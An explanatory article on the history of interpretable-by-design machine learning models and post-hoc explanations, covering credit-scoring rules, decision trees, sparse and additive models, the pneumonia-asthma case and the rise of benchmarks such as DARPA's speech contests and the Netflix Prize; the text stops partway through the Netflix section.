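# How machine learning moved from interpretable-by-design models to explaining black boxes

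## What interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The resulting rules, called a model, can fit on a page or be far too large for anyone to follow. Researchers have tried to make models understandable in two ways. Some restrict the model from the start so that a person can read it. Others let the model become as complicated as the task seems to need, then build a separate method to explain its outputs. Readable models were a strong line of research from the 1980s. After 2012, when deep neural networks began to take over much of the field, most work on understanding models turned to explaining them after training.

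A refused loan shows the difference. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, ran a public competition using data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their house. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, ran a rule-learning algorithm on these data and rounded off the cut-offs it produced. Their rules approve anyone who meets either of two sets of conditions:

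- revolving debt (mostly credit cards) at or below 60% of the credit limit, more than 85% of credit agreements never delinquent, accounts more than four years old on average, and no delinquency in the last 12 months; or
- revolving debt at or below 40% of the limit, and no credit inquiry in the last two years.

Everyone else is refused, and the rules show why. An applicant whose debt is 65% of the limit fails both sets, so "high debt" fully explains the refusal. Hind and colleagues wanted a stand-in for a loan officer's judgement, but the rules also predict actual repayment with 71% accuracy.

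*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a credit approval system, trained on the same FICO data, in which a small neural network estimates how likely the customer is to repay. Nobody can read a reason off the network's internal numbers, so a second program, the Contrastive Explanations Method, looks for a small change to the application that would have flipped the result. For example, a refused applicant might learn that the average age of their accounts would have to rise from 73 months to 80 (these figures are made up). *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) compares three ways of presenting a credit approval system of this kind to users.

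That is useful to the applicant, but the 80-month figure applies only to them, whereas the four-year cut-off in the rules applies to everybody, and anyone can see which other conditions go with it. An applicant with different debts might get another number or be told about a different item altogether, and neither applicant learns how the network treats account age in general.

A readable model was slightly less accurate than the best model on these data. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that their IBM team's entry to the FICO competition had two rules of three conditions each. It predicted 72% of cases correctly, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. The entry took first place in a test where data scientists saw the explanations and had to guess the model's output, and were scored on accuracy and speed. This test favours rules, since a person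 who has the complete rules can work out the output exactly.

### Features, training and networks

The items in an application, such as debt or account age, are the model's features. Training means using an algorithm to adjust the model until its outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. Prediction means running the trained model on a new case.

A neural network consists of arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A deep network has many layers. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there may be millions or billions of them, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything that has a name.

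### Interpretable models and black boxes

An interpretable model is a model constrained in form so that a person can follow how it reaches its predictions. "Interpretable by design" means the same thing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, put the weight on the word "constrained". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading critic of the turn to explaining black boxes. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as an optimisation problem:

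$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \; + \; C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model from a family $\mathcal{F}$, the $z_i$ are the $n$ training cases, and the loss measures how wrong the model is on each. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read; for a rule list, it might be the number of rules. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. If $C$ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The designer can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum of five rules. Without the penalty and the limits, this is ordinary training for accuracy.

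The right penalty depends on the subject. For tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns where each column already has a meaning, a short model is usually easier to read. Brevity doesn't help with photographs, because using only a few pixels would not make a model clearer. For images, Rudin and colleagues prefer models that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples. They also accept degrees of interpretability, from models whose whole calculation a person can check to models that a person can follow only in part.

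A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are usually too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because it is a trade secret. Rudin judges from its documentation that it would otherwise be interpretable. Publishing COMPAS would therefore let people see how it works, but most readers still could not follow a large network if all its weights were published.

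### Post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) imagine a bank that wants to keep its complicated approval process but has to satisfy several audiences. A refused applicant wants to know what to change. A loan officer checking an approval wants to see similar customers the bank also approved. An executive wants a general picture of the model and might get a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one.

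A set of readable rules is an interpretable model only if the rules themselves make the decisions. Hind and colleagues trained their rule-learning algorithm on repayment records, so its rules were an interpretable model. As Arya and colleagues note, the bank could instead run the same algorithm on the outputs of its existing model. The new rules might look just as clear, but they would be a post-hoc explanation because the complicated existing model would still make the decisions.

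Post-hoc explanation has practical advantages. Explaining a finished model cannot harm its performance, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for language-processing networks. It also suits courts and bank auditors, who examine models that already exist. Designing an interpretable model tends to mean starting afresh for each task, and according to the survey, industry rarely does it.

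A post-hoc explanation may be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights do not show how the system reached any answer. So a study showing that explanations help users does not establish that the explanations are faithful.

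An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the original model does not use race.

Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make that model redundant. This argument is persuasive for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but less so for narrower claims. A lender can test the claim about 80 months by changing the figure and running the network again, and the claim may be exactly true, though it describes only a very small part of the network's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg also think an explanation necessarily loses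 information, but they conclude only that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, instead of treating each counterexample as a refutation.

They are equally wary of the label "inherently interpretable" and treat it as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Some researchers took these weights to be a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect the network's reasoning. Madsen and colleagues describe a more mixed case, a network that answers questions by first writing out a readable plan, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". A person can follow the plan but may not be able to see how the network came up with it. The loan rules don't need this kind of checking, because anyone can work through them by hand.

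### Lipton's division and his objection

Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary in this area. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, while Rudin distinguishes sharply between them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) was the most influential early attempt to clarify the terms. It divided the field's claims into those about transparency, or how a model works, and those about post-hoc explanation, or what else users can learn from the model.

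Transparency can mean several things. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, will arrive at a single solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

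Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. No one can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind, and it may be harder to simulate than a compact network. Long rule lists and deep decision trees have the same problem, although a single prediction can follow a short path through even a very large tree. Linear models can also lack decomposability. To match a network on raw data, they often need features so heavily processed that they mean little to a reader. Even the weights on familiar features can mislead. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

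The objection is strong against the habit of calling whole families of models interpretable. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) concede in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions are no longer very interpretable. The objection is much weaker against Rudin's definition, under which a linear model too large to read fails to meet the constraint. Neither side supplies a threshold. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and Lipton remarks that the meaning of a "reasonable" time might vary by only several orders of magnitude.

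Lipton thought post-hoc explanations could be useful. Human brains are not transparent in any of these senses, yet people still explain their decisions to one another, sometimes helpfully. He also warned that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that were actually discriminatory, and a designer who tunes a model's explanations to please their audience could, knowingly or not, make them similarly misleading.

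### From decision trees to language models

Readable models are older than computers, since mathematicians were fitting linear models to data at the start of the 19th century. The first decision-tree algorithm appeared in 1963. In 1984 the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues published CART, which builds a tree of threshold questions from data and became the standard method. Two years later Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. In *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau (2024) treats trees and additive models as the field's first response to opaque learning.

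Research on neural networks revived in the same years. A 1986 paper showed how to train networks of several layers by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error. In the 1990s some researchers extracted rules from trained networks. As the internet supplied more data, opaque methods began to scale better than interpretable ones. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs. Molnar and colleagues date the boom in interpretability research to about 2015, based on publications and web searches, and the name "explainable AI" came into use around 2016. Bau observed that by 2024 large language models such as ChatGPT were driving interest in the subject, and explaining these models is still its central problem in 2026.

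Opaque learned models are as old as the field, so its history is not a clean shift from readable models to opaque ones. In the *Mind* article that proposed the imitation game, Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. People also looked inside networks well before 2012. Bau reports that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, examined the weights of a small network that had learned to recognise symmetrical rows of pixels, and found a method they could understand.

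Work on interpretable models also continued. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to find the best possible tree, rather than just a good one like those CART produces. Rudin and colleagues report that by 2021, programs could do this within about ten minutes for thousands of cases and a few dozen yes-or-no features. Researchers have also developed new additive models, including versions that use a small neural network to draw each curve. Bau notes that practitioners still use both trees and additive models where the inputs are few and meaningful.

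So the change was in proportion and prestige. There is less evidence about prestige than about publications, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the matter. Rudin, who builds interpretable models, complained in 2018 that universities were training researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that the standard software toolkits offered little support for those methods.

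## How sparse, additive and rule-based models work

People wrote readable rules by hand before programs learned them from data. In the 1970s, AI researchers built expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on infections and grew to about 500 rules. A typical rule, from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, applies to an organism that is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and stains gram-negative in a standard laboratory test. Its conclusion is that there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism is a bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number that medical experts chose on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

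MYCIN worked backwards from what it had to find out. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and checked the conditions of each. If it lacked the facts to check a condition, it looked for other rules that could supply them, and if those failed, it asked the doctor. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would show the rule it was trying to apply. One of its questions was whether the laboratory had added penicillinase to a blood culture. The rule behind this question counted penicillinase as weak evidence (0.4) that a gram-positive organism in the blood was a contaminant. Typing WHY again showed the rule that depended on whether the organism was a contaminant, and typing HOW showed the rules MYCIN had used to reach an earlier conclusion.

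These explanations were faithful because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran. But a doctor could still wonder why anyone believed a rule. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of a book on the MYCIN experiments, concedes that the rules mixed causes, definitions, rules of thumb and chance correlations without distinguishing them. MYCIN did very well in studies of its decisions, but the researchers never tested it on hospital wards, and they retired its infection rules in 1978.

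Writing the rules was slow. *Knowledge Engineering*, an earlier chapter of the same book, describes the routine. An expert proposed a rule, a programmer entered it and reran old cases, the two discussed whatever had broken, and the expert then tried new cases until something else went wrong. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, and sometimes they had to learn how the program would use the new rule, although the researchers had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, put the usual pace at a few rules per person per day, when a complex task might need hundreds or thousands.

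Large collections of rules were also hard to maintain. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to configure the machines its customers ordered. XCON grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to 6,200 in 1987, and about half of them changed every year, as Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. It still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. Being able to read any one rule did little to help a person predict how changing it would affect the others.

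### Learning a decision tree

Quinlan avoided this bottleneck by giving a program past cases with known outcomes and letting it find the rules. He cites a letter in which Westinghouse credited a tree-learning program with raising revenue at a nuclear fuel operation by more than ten million dollars a year. Rudin's 2012 course notes, *Decision Trees*, describe an oil and gas system at BP in which learned trees replaced 2,500 hand-designed rules.

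A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer determines the next question. CART, the standard method for choosing the questions, tries every feature and every cut-off, and keeps the question that divides the cases into the purest groups. It measures impurity with the Gini index, which for two outcomes is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of cases in the group with one of the outcomes. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back) have different outcomes. It is 0 when all the outcomes are the same and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

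Suppose a hospital has records of 100 pneumonia patients, of whom 40 died. The impurity is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. The program tries splitting them by whether they were breathing faster than 30 times a minute. Of the 60 slower breathers, 10 died, which gives an impurity of 0.278. Of the 40 faster breathers, 30 died, which gives 0.375. The program weights each group by its size:

$$\frac{60}{100} \times 0.278 + \frac{40}{100} \times 0.375 = 0.317$$

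The question therefore cuts the impurity from 0.48 to 0.317. If no other question lowers it further, this one goes at the top of the tree, and the program repeats the search within each of the two groups. Quinlan's method, ID3, worked the same way but measured how much information, in bits, each question supplied about the outcome.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best question available at each step and never goes back. Greedy programs are fast, and Quinlan reports correct trees for up to 30,000 cases after only a few rounds, but he warns that ID3 may overlook better trees. For example, suppose patients die if they receive exactly one of two drugs and survive if they receive both or neither, and the four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either drug alone leaves two groups in which half the patients died, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and neither question seems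 useful, even though the two together predict every death.

The justification for building trees greedily is that finding the best tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly when the problem is large. Rudin and colleagues think the field accepted this justification too readily, and that greedy trees tend to be less accurate and harder to read than they need to be.

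A tree that keeps growing ends up with a separate leaf, or end point, for almost every patient. It then fits the old records perfectly but predicts new cases badly, a failure called overfitting. CART deals with this by growing a large tree and then pruning it to minimize the number of errors plus a constant $C$ for every leaf. In the example, a tree with no questions predicts survival for everybody and makes 40 errors, for a total of $40 + C$. The tree with one question makes 20 errors, 10 in each group, for a total of $20 + 2C$. Pruning therefore keeps the question if $C$ is below 20. To choose $C$, the program sets aside some of the data and picks the value that gives the best predictions on it.

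Quinlan preferred small decision trees. When two trees fit the training cases equally well, he expected the simpler one to do better on new cases. Favoring smaller trees improved prediction and also kept the trees readable, so for a time researchers didn't have to choose between the two.

Each path through a tree is an if-then rule. C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, writes these rules out separately and drops any condition from a rule if the rule predicts better without it. Other programs learn a decision list, in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction, or a decision set, in which the rules have no order. Some later programs search for the best list instead of building one greedily.

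A reader can check each cut-off in a tree against what doctors know and overrule the prediction at a leaf. Editing a question near the top is riskier, because it changes which patients reach the questions below. The top question is also weaker evidence about the disease than it looks. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used software toolkit, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. Size also soon becomes a problem. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree with ten levels of questions may have 1,024 leaves.

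The usual remedy for the instability of a single decision tree is a random forest, which trains many trees on random samples of the cases and features and combines their predictions. A forest is more stable than a single tree and often more accurate. But it is a black box, because nobody can follow how several hundred trees together produce a prediction, even though each tree is readable on its own.

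### Sparse linear models and point scores

Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the features, then converts it to a probability. Each feature has one weight that a reader can inspect or change, but this becomes difficult when there are many weights.

A sparse model is one in which most of the weights are exactly zero, so that the reader can ignore those features. The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, produces such models by adding a penalty to the training error:

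$$\min_{b,\,w} \; \text{Loss}(b, w) + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 or −0.5 adds $0.5\lambda$ to the total, so it has to reduce the error by more than that to be worth keeping. In the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.1, weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.08 become 0.4, −0.2 and 0. A penalty on the squared weights leaves many small weights and few zeros, because its pull towards zero weakens as a weight shrinks.

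The lasso can give a relevant feature a coefficient of zero. If two features carry nearly the same information, it may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample of patients could reverse the choice. If the outcome depends on hundreds of features, a large $\lambda$ produces a short but inaccurate model, and a small $\lambda$ produces one that is too long to read.

Point scores also make the weights whole numbers, so a person can add them up without a computer. Doctors have long used them. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* describes one example, the Fine score for pneumonia. It starts with a rule that puts patients under 50 with no other illness and no worrying physical findings in the lowest risk class. Everyone else gets points based on age, sex, other illnesses, the physical examination and laboratory results, and the total places them in one of four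 higher classes.

Choosing good whole-number points is computationally harder than fitting a lasso, because a program cannot improve them through small, smooth adjustments. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) presents SLIM, a method that could choose these points for datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of features, which is more than most medical datasets contained. According to the paper, researchers had "mostly neglected" interpretable models for two decades, although earlier work on expert systems had treated them as the ultimate goal.

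### Additive models

A linear model can only draw a straight line for each feature, and many medical risks do not follow one. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found that the risk of dying from pneumonia was low for body temperatures between 36 and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range and much higher above 40.5°C. No single weight on temperature can express this. A generalized additive model can, because it replaces each weight with a curve:

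$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

$E[y]$ is the expected outcome, here the probability of death. The function $g$ converts it to a scale on which effects add up, usually the logarithm of the odds. The constant $b$ sets the baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. If the baseline risk is 10%, then $b$ is about −2.2. A fever that adds 1 point brings the total to −1.2, or a risk of about 23%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

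The difficulty in fitting the curves is that features overlap. Older patients also tend to have more illnesses, so a curve for age that ignored everything else would pick up part of the effect of illness. The classic solution is backfitting, which Breiman and Jerome Friedman published in 1985. For a numerical outcome, it goes like this:

1. Set $b$ to the average outcome and make every curve flat at zero.
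2. Take one feature. Subtract $b$ and the current values of all the other curves from each patient's outcome, and fit a smooth curve to what is left.
3. Shift the new curve up or down so that it averages zero across the patients.
4. Do the same for the next feature, and keep going round until the curves stop changing.

On the second pass, the program subtracts its estimate of the effect of illness from the outcomes before refitting the age curve, which removes some of the illness effect that the first pass wrongly attributed to age. For yes-or-no outcomes, the program runs a version of the same loop on the log-odds scale.

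Adding up separate curves rules out interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The GA2M, an extension that Caruana's group developed, allows some of them back in:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The program first fits the best model it can without pairs of features. It then ranks every pair by how much of the remaining error it explains and adds the top few. Held-out data determines how many to add. A reader can view each pair's effect as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the risk. In the pneumonia model, one map shows risk rising with age among patients without cancer but falling with age among those who have it. The model leaves out interactions among three or more features because no flat picture would show them clearly.

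Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so an editor can delete one without shifting the average score. This makes additive models easier to edit than trees, but they become hard to read when they have too many graphs. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms to predict which hospital patients would return within 30 days. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, so they suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to that patient's score. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the four largest terms all counted previous hospital stays. This list is faithful in a way that a post-hoc explanation may not be, because its entries are the numbers the model adds up. But it describes only one patient, and a reader would have to look at thousands of graphs to know how the model might score others.

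### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who don't need a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on a second dataset they led by only about 0.02. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

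The project also tested a rule-learning program, which was less accurate than the networks. It produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals admitted these patients at once, often directly to intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and probably sought help sooner. They got such good care that they died less often than other patients.

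The rule described the records correctly, but the project wanted to use predictions to decide who should get that care. A model that had learned the pattern might send asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them look safe.

Nobody could read the networks to find out whether they had also learned that asthma was protective. Caruana and colleagues are certain that they had, which is an inference but a reasonable one, since the networks were the better learners and had the same data. The team could have fixed this particular problem, perhaps by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive care and so appear to be at lower risk than they are. The researchers set the networks aside and used logistic regression. That model had also learned that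 asthma was protective, but they could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained on 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352, the same split as in the original study. They compared additive models with logistic regression, random forests and LogitBoost, which adds up many small models, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives the AUCs for this dataset and the readmission data.

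| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On pneumonia, the readable models scored higher than the forests and LogitBoost, though all the scores were within 0.015 of each other. The paper did not train a new neural network, but Caruana says the GA2M is as accurate as the best of the old ones, which fits with the old networks' lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression. The GA2M used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, and they contributed little. The curves mattered more. For the logistic regression, doctors had divided each measurement into ranges by hand, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M these ranges instead of the raw numbers, it lost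 about 0.01, most of its lead over logistic regression.

The GA2M had learned the asthma pattern too, but this time it was visible as one of 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the term, so that asthma has no direct effect on the score, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. A medical expert has to choose the size of the increase, because the asthmatics in the records had usually received intensive care and the right number can't be estimated from their outcomes.

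Removing asthma from the data and retraining would not be safe, because correlated features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, could absorb part of its effect. Caruana advises leaving such variables in during training, so that their effect is easy to find, and editing the model afterwards.

The graphs also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The old rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. Its rules had alerted the researchers to a problem in the data, but the researchers could not learn from them everything a more accurate model might have learned.

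The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as 0, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

Other features of the graphs are harder to interpret. Risk jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently. Either jump could also be an accident of the sample, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect. Readers can see exactly how the model uses age, but they need other evidence to explain why age matters.

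Measuring accuracy on held-out patients would not have revealed the asthma problem, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data. A repaired model would probably score slightly worse on them. Whether the repair makes the model better depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many of its customers will survive should keep the asthma term unchanged.

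## How benchmarks made predictive accuracy the measure of progress

The pneumonia project ranked its models by how well they predicted what happened to patients they had not seen. In the 1990s researchers were coming to compare most learning programs this way, and more and more often they did it in public, on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score for ranking competing methods. It usually works like this:

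1. A sponsor, often a government agency or a company, chooses something to predict and collects examples with known answers.
2. The sponsor announces how it will score the predictions, releases most of the examples and keeps the others hidden.
3. Teams train any kind of model they like on the released examples.
4. A referee tests the models on the hidden examples and publishes a ranking. The sponsor may give the top team a grant or a prize, and reviewers and employers may take the ranking into account too.

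The score is normally an average over the hidden examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it for a model $f$ and $n$ examples as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for the gap between the prediction and the answer. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the score is the share of wrong answers. The model enters the formula only through its predictions, so a three-line rule list and a network with a million weights tie if they give the same answers. The formula that Rudin and colleagues use to define interpretable models adds a penalty for being hard to read. A benchmark normally has no such term.

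A good score predicts good performance on new cases only if the hidden examples are independent of the models, there are enough of them, and they come from the same population as the new cases. A model that gets 90% of 1,000 hidden examples right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 88% to 92%, so a lead of half a percentage point on such a test may be luck. If a hospital had used one of the pneumonia models to send asthmatics home, their care would have changed, and new cases would no longer have come from the same population as the hidden examples.

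### The speech contest at DARPA

In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwriting, and each tested its program on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the results on punch cards. When they tried another team's method on these characters, it recognised only 19.6% of them, compared with 78.4% in that team's own test. Highleyman offered to post the data to anyone who paid for copying and delivery, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete.

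DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded much of the AI research of that period and checked little of it. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history commissioned by the agency, which says that programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from one project in the early 1970s, it received little funding until the mid-1980s.

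In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the team with the most correct words would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Koch and Peterson say that Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Orr and Kang credit Wayne with the whole scheme, which became known as the common task framework. But DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop that March, names Sears as the manager of the speech programme and mentions that a dress rehearsal of the tests had already taken place.

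The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, oversaw the tests. According to documents at the Linguistic Data Consortium, the bureau selected new test material for October 1987 and gave the laboratories standard scoring software. It had discussed the procedure with them in the summer of 1986, so they had some say in how they would be judged.

One entry was a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. It labelled stretches of sound as likely consonants and vowels, then searched for words that fitted the labels. It used more than 150 rules for how pronunciation could vary, which a linguist could read and dispute. For example, one rule allowed for a speaker who says "Columbia" with three syllables instead of four.

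The other contestant, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. The model has one set of probabilities for moving from state to state and another for what a microphone would pick up in each state. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit recorded speech, and the program then searches for the sequence of words most likely to have produced a new recording. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, BBN's final report to DARPA, explain that the system needed only recordings and their transcripts. Nobody had to mark where each sound began, so adding data took little work.

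The hidden Markov model won narrowly in 1987 and by a clear margin the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams. John Makhoul, who helped build the model, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Makhoul is not a neutral source, but the linguists had agreed to the same test.

BBN's system also had a pronunciation dictionary and could use rules to generate alternative pronunciations, so this was not quite a contest between statistics and rules. Schwartz and colleagues were surprised to find that the system did best with a single pronunciation for each word. The probabilities already captured most of the variation that the rules described. At BBN's suggestion, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternative pronunciations from its later system, Sphinx, which improved dramatically. Sharing methods had let one team's discovery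 help another within a few years, as Sears had intended.

The result was also weak evidence about readable models for loans or pneumonia, because the individual numbers in a sound recording mean nothing alone, whereas a doctor can interpret a patient's age or temperature. The count of wrong words was also a crude score, since mishearing "a" as "the" counted as much as getting a ship's name wrong.

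### From speech to everything else

DARPA's approach spread partly because it brought in money. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other kind of speech and language programme could have won American funding in the mid-1980s. Not all the researchers enjoyed the approach, and one compared it to being back in first grade, but it gave them targets they could work towards every day. Some laboratories began testing their systems every hour on held-out data, and a few joined the contests without DARPA funding.

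According to Church and Hestness, few papers on language processing had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all had one ten years later. Machine learning was slower to change, and they recall that its main conference, now called NeurIPS, was mostly theoretical until fairly recently. In the 1990s researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, which became a standard first test for new methods. Current methods classify about 99.87% of its test images correctly.

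Companies and conferences started running contests of their own. The KDD Cup, an annual competition attached to a data-mining conference, began in 1997. In its second year, entrants had to decide which lapsed donors to a veterans' charity should get a letter. Each letter cost 68 cents, and the organisers ranked the entries by how much money they would have raised after postage, which was very close to what the charity wanted.

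As researchers reused the same datasets, the institutions that had made them gained influence over what the field worked on. One of the researchers behind a study of about 400 institutions told AIhub that datasets from about 12 of them made up at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers of 17,770 films, and kept back about three million more for testing. The score was the root mean squared error:

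$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2}$$

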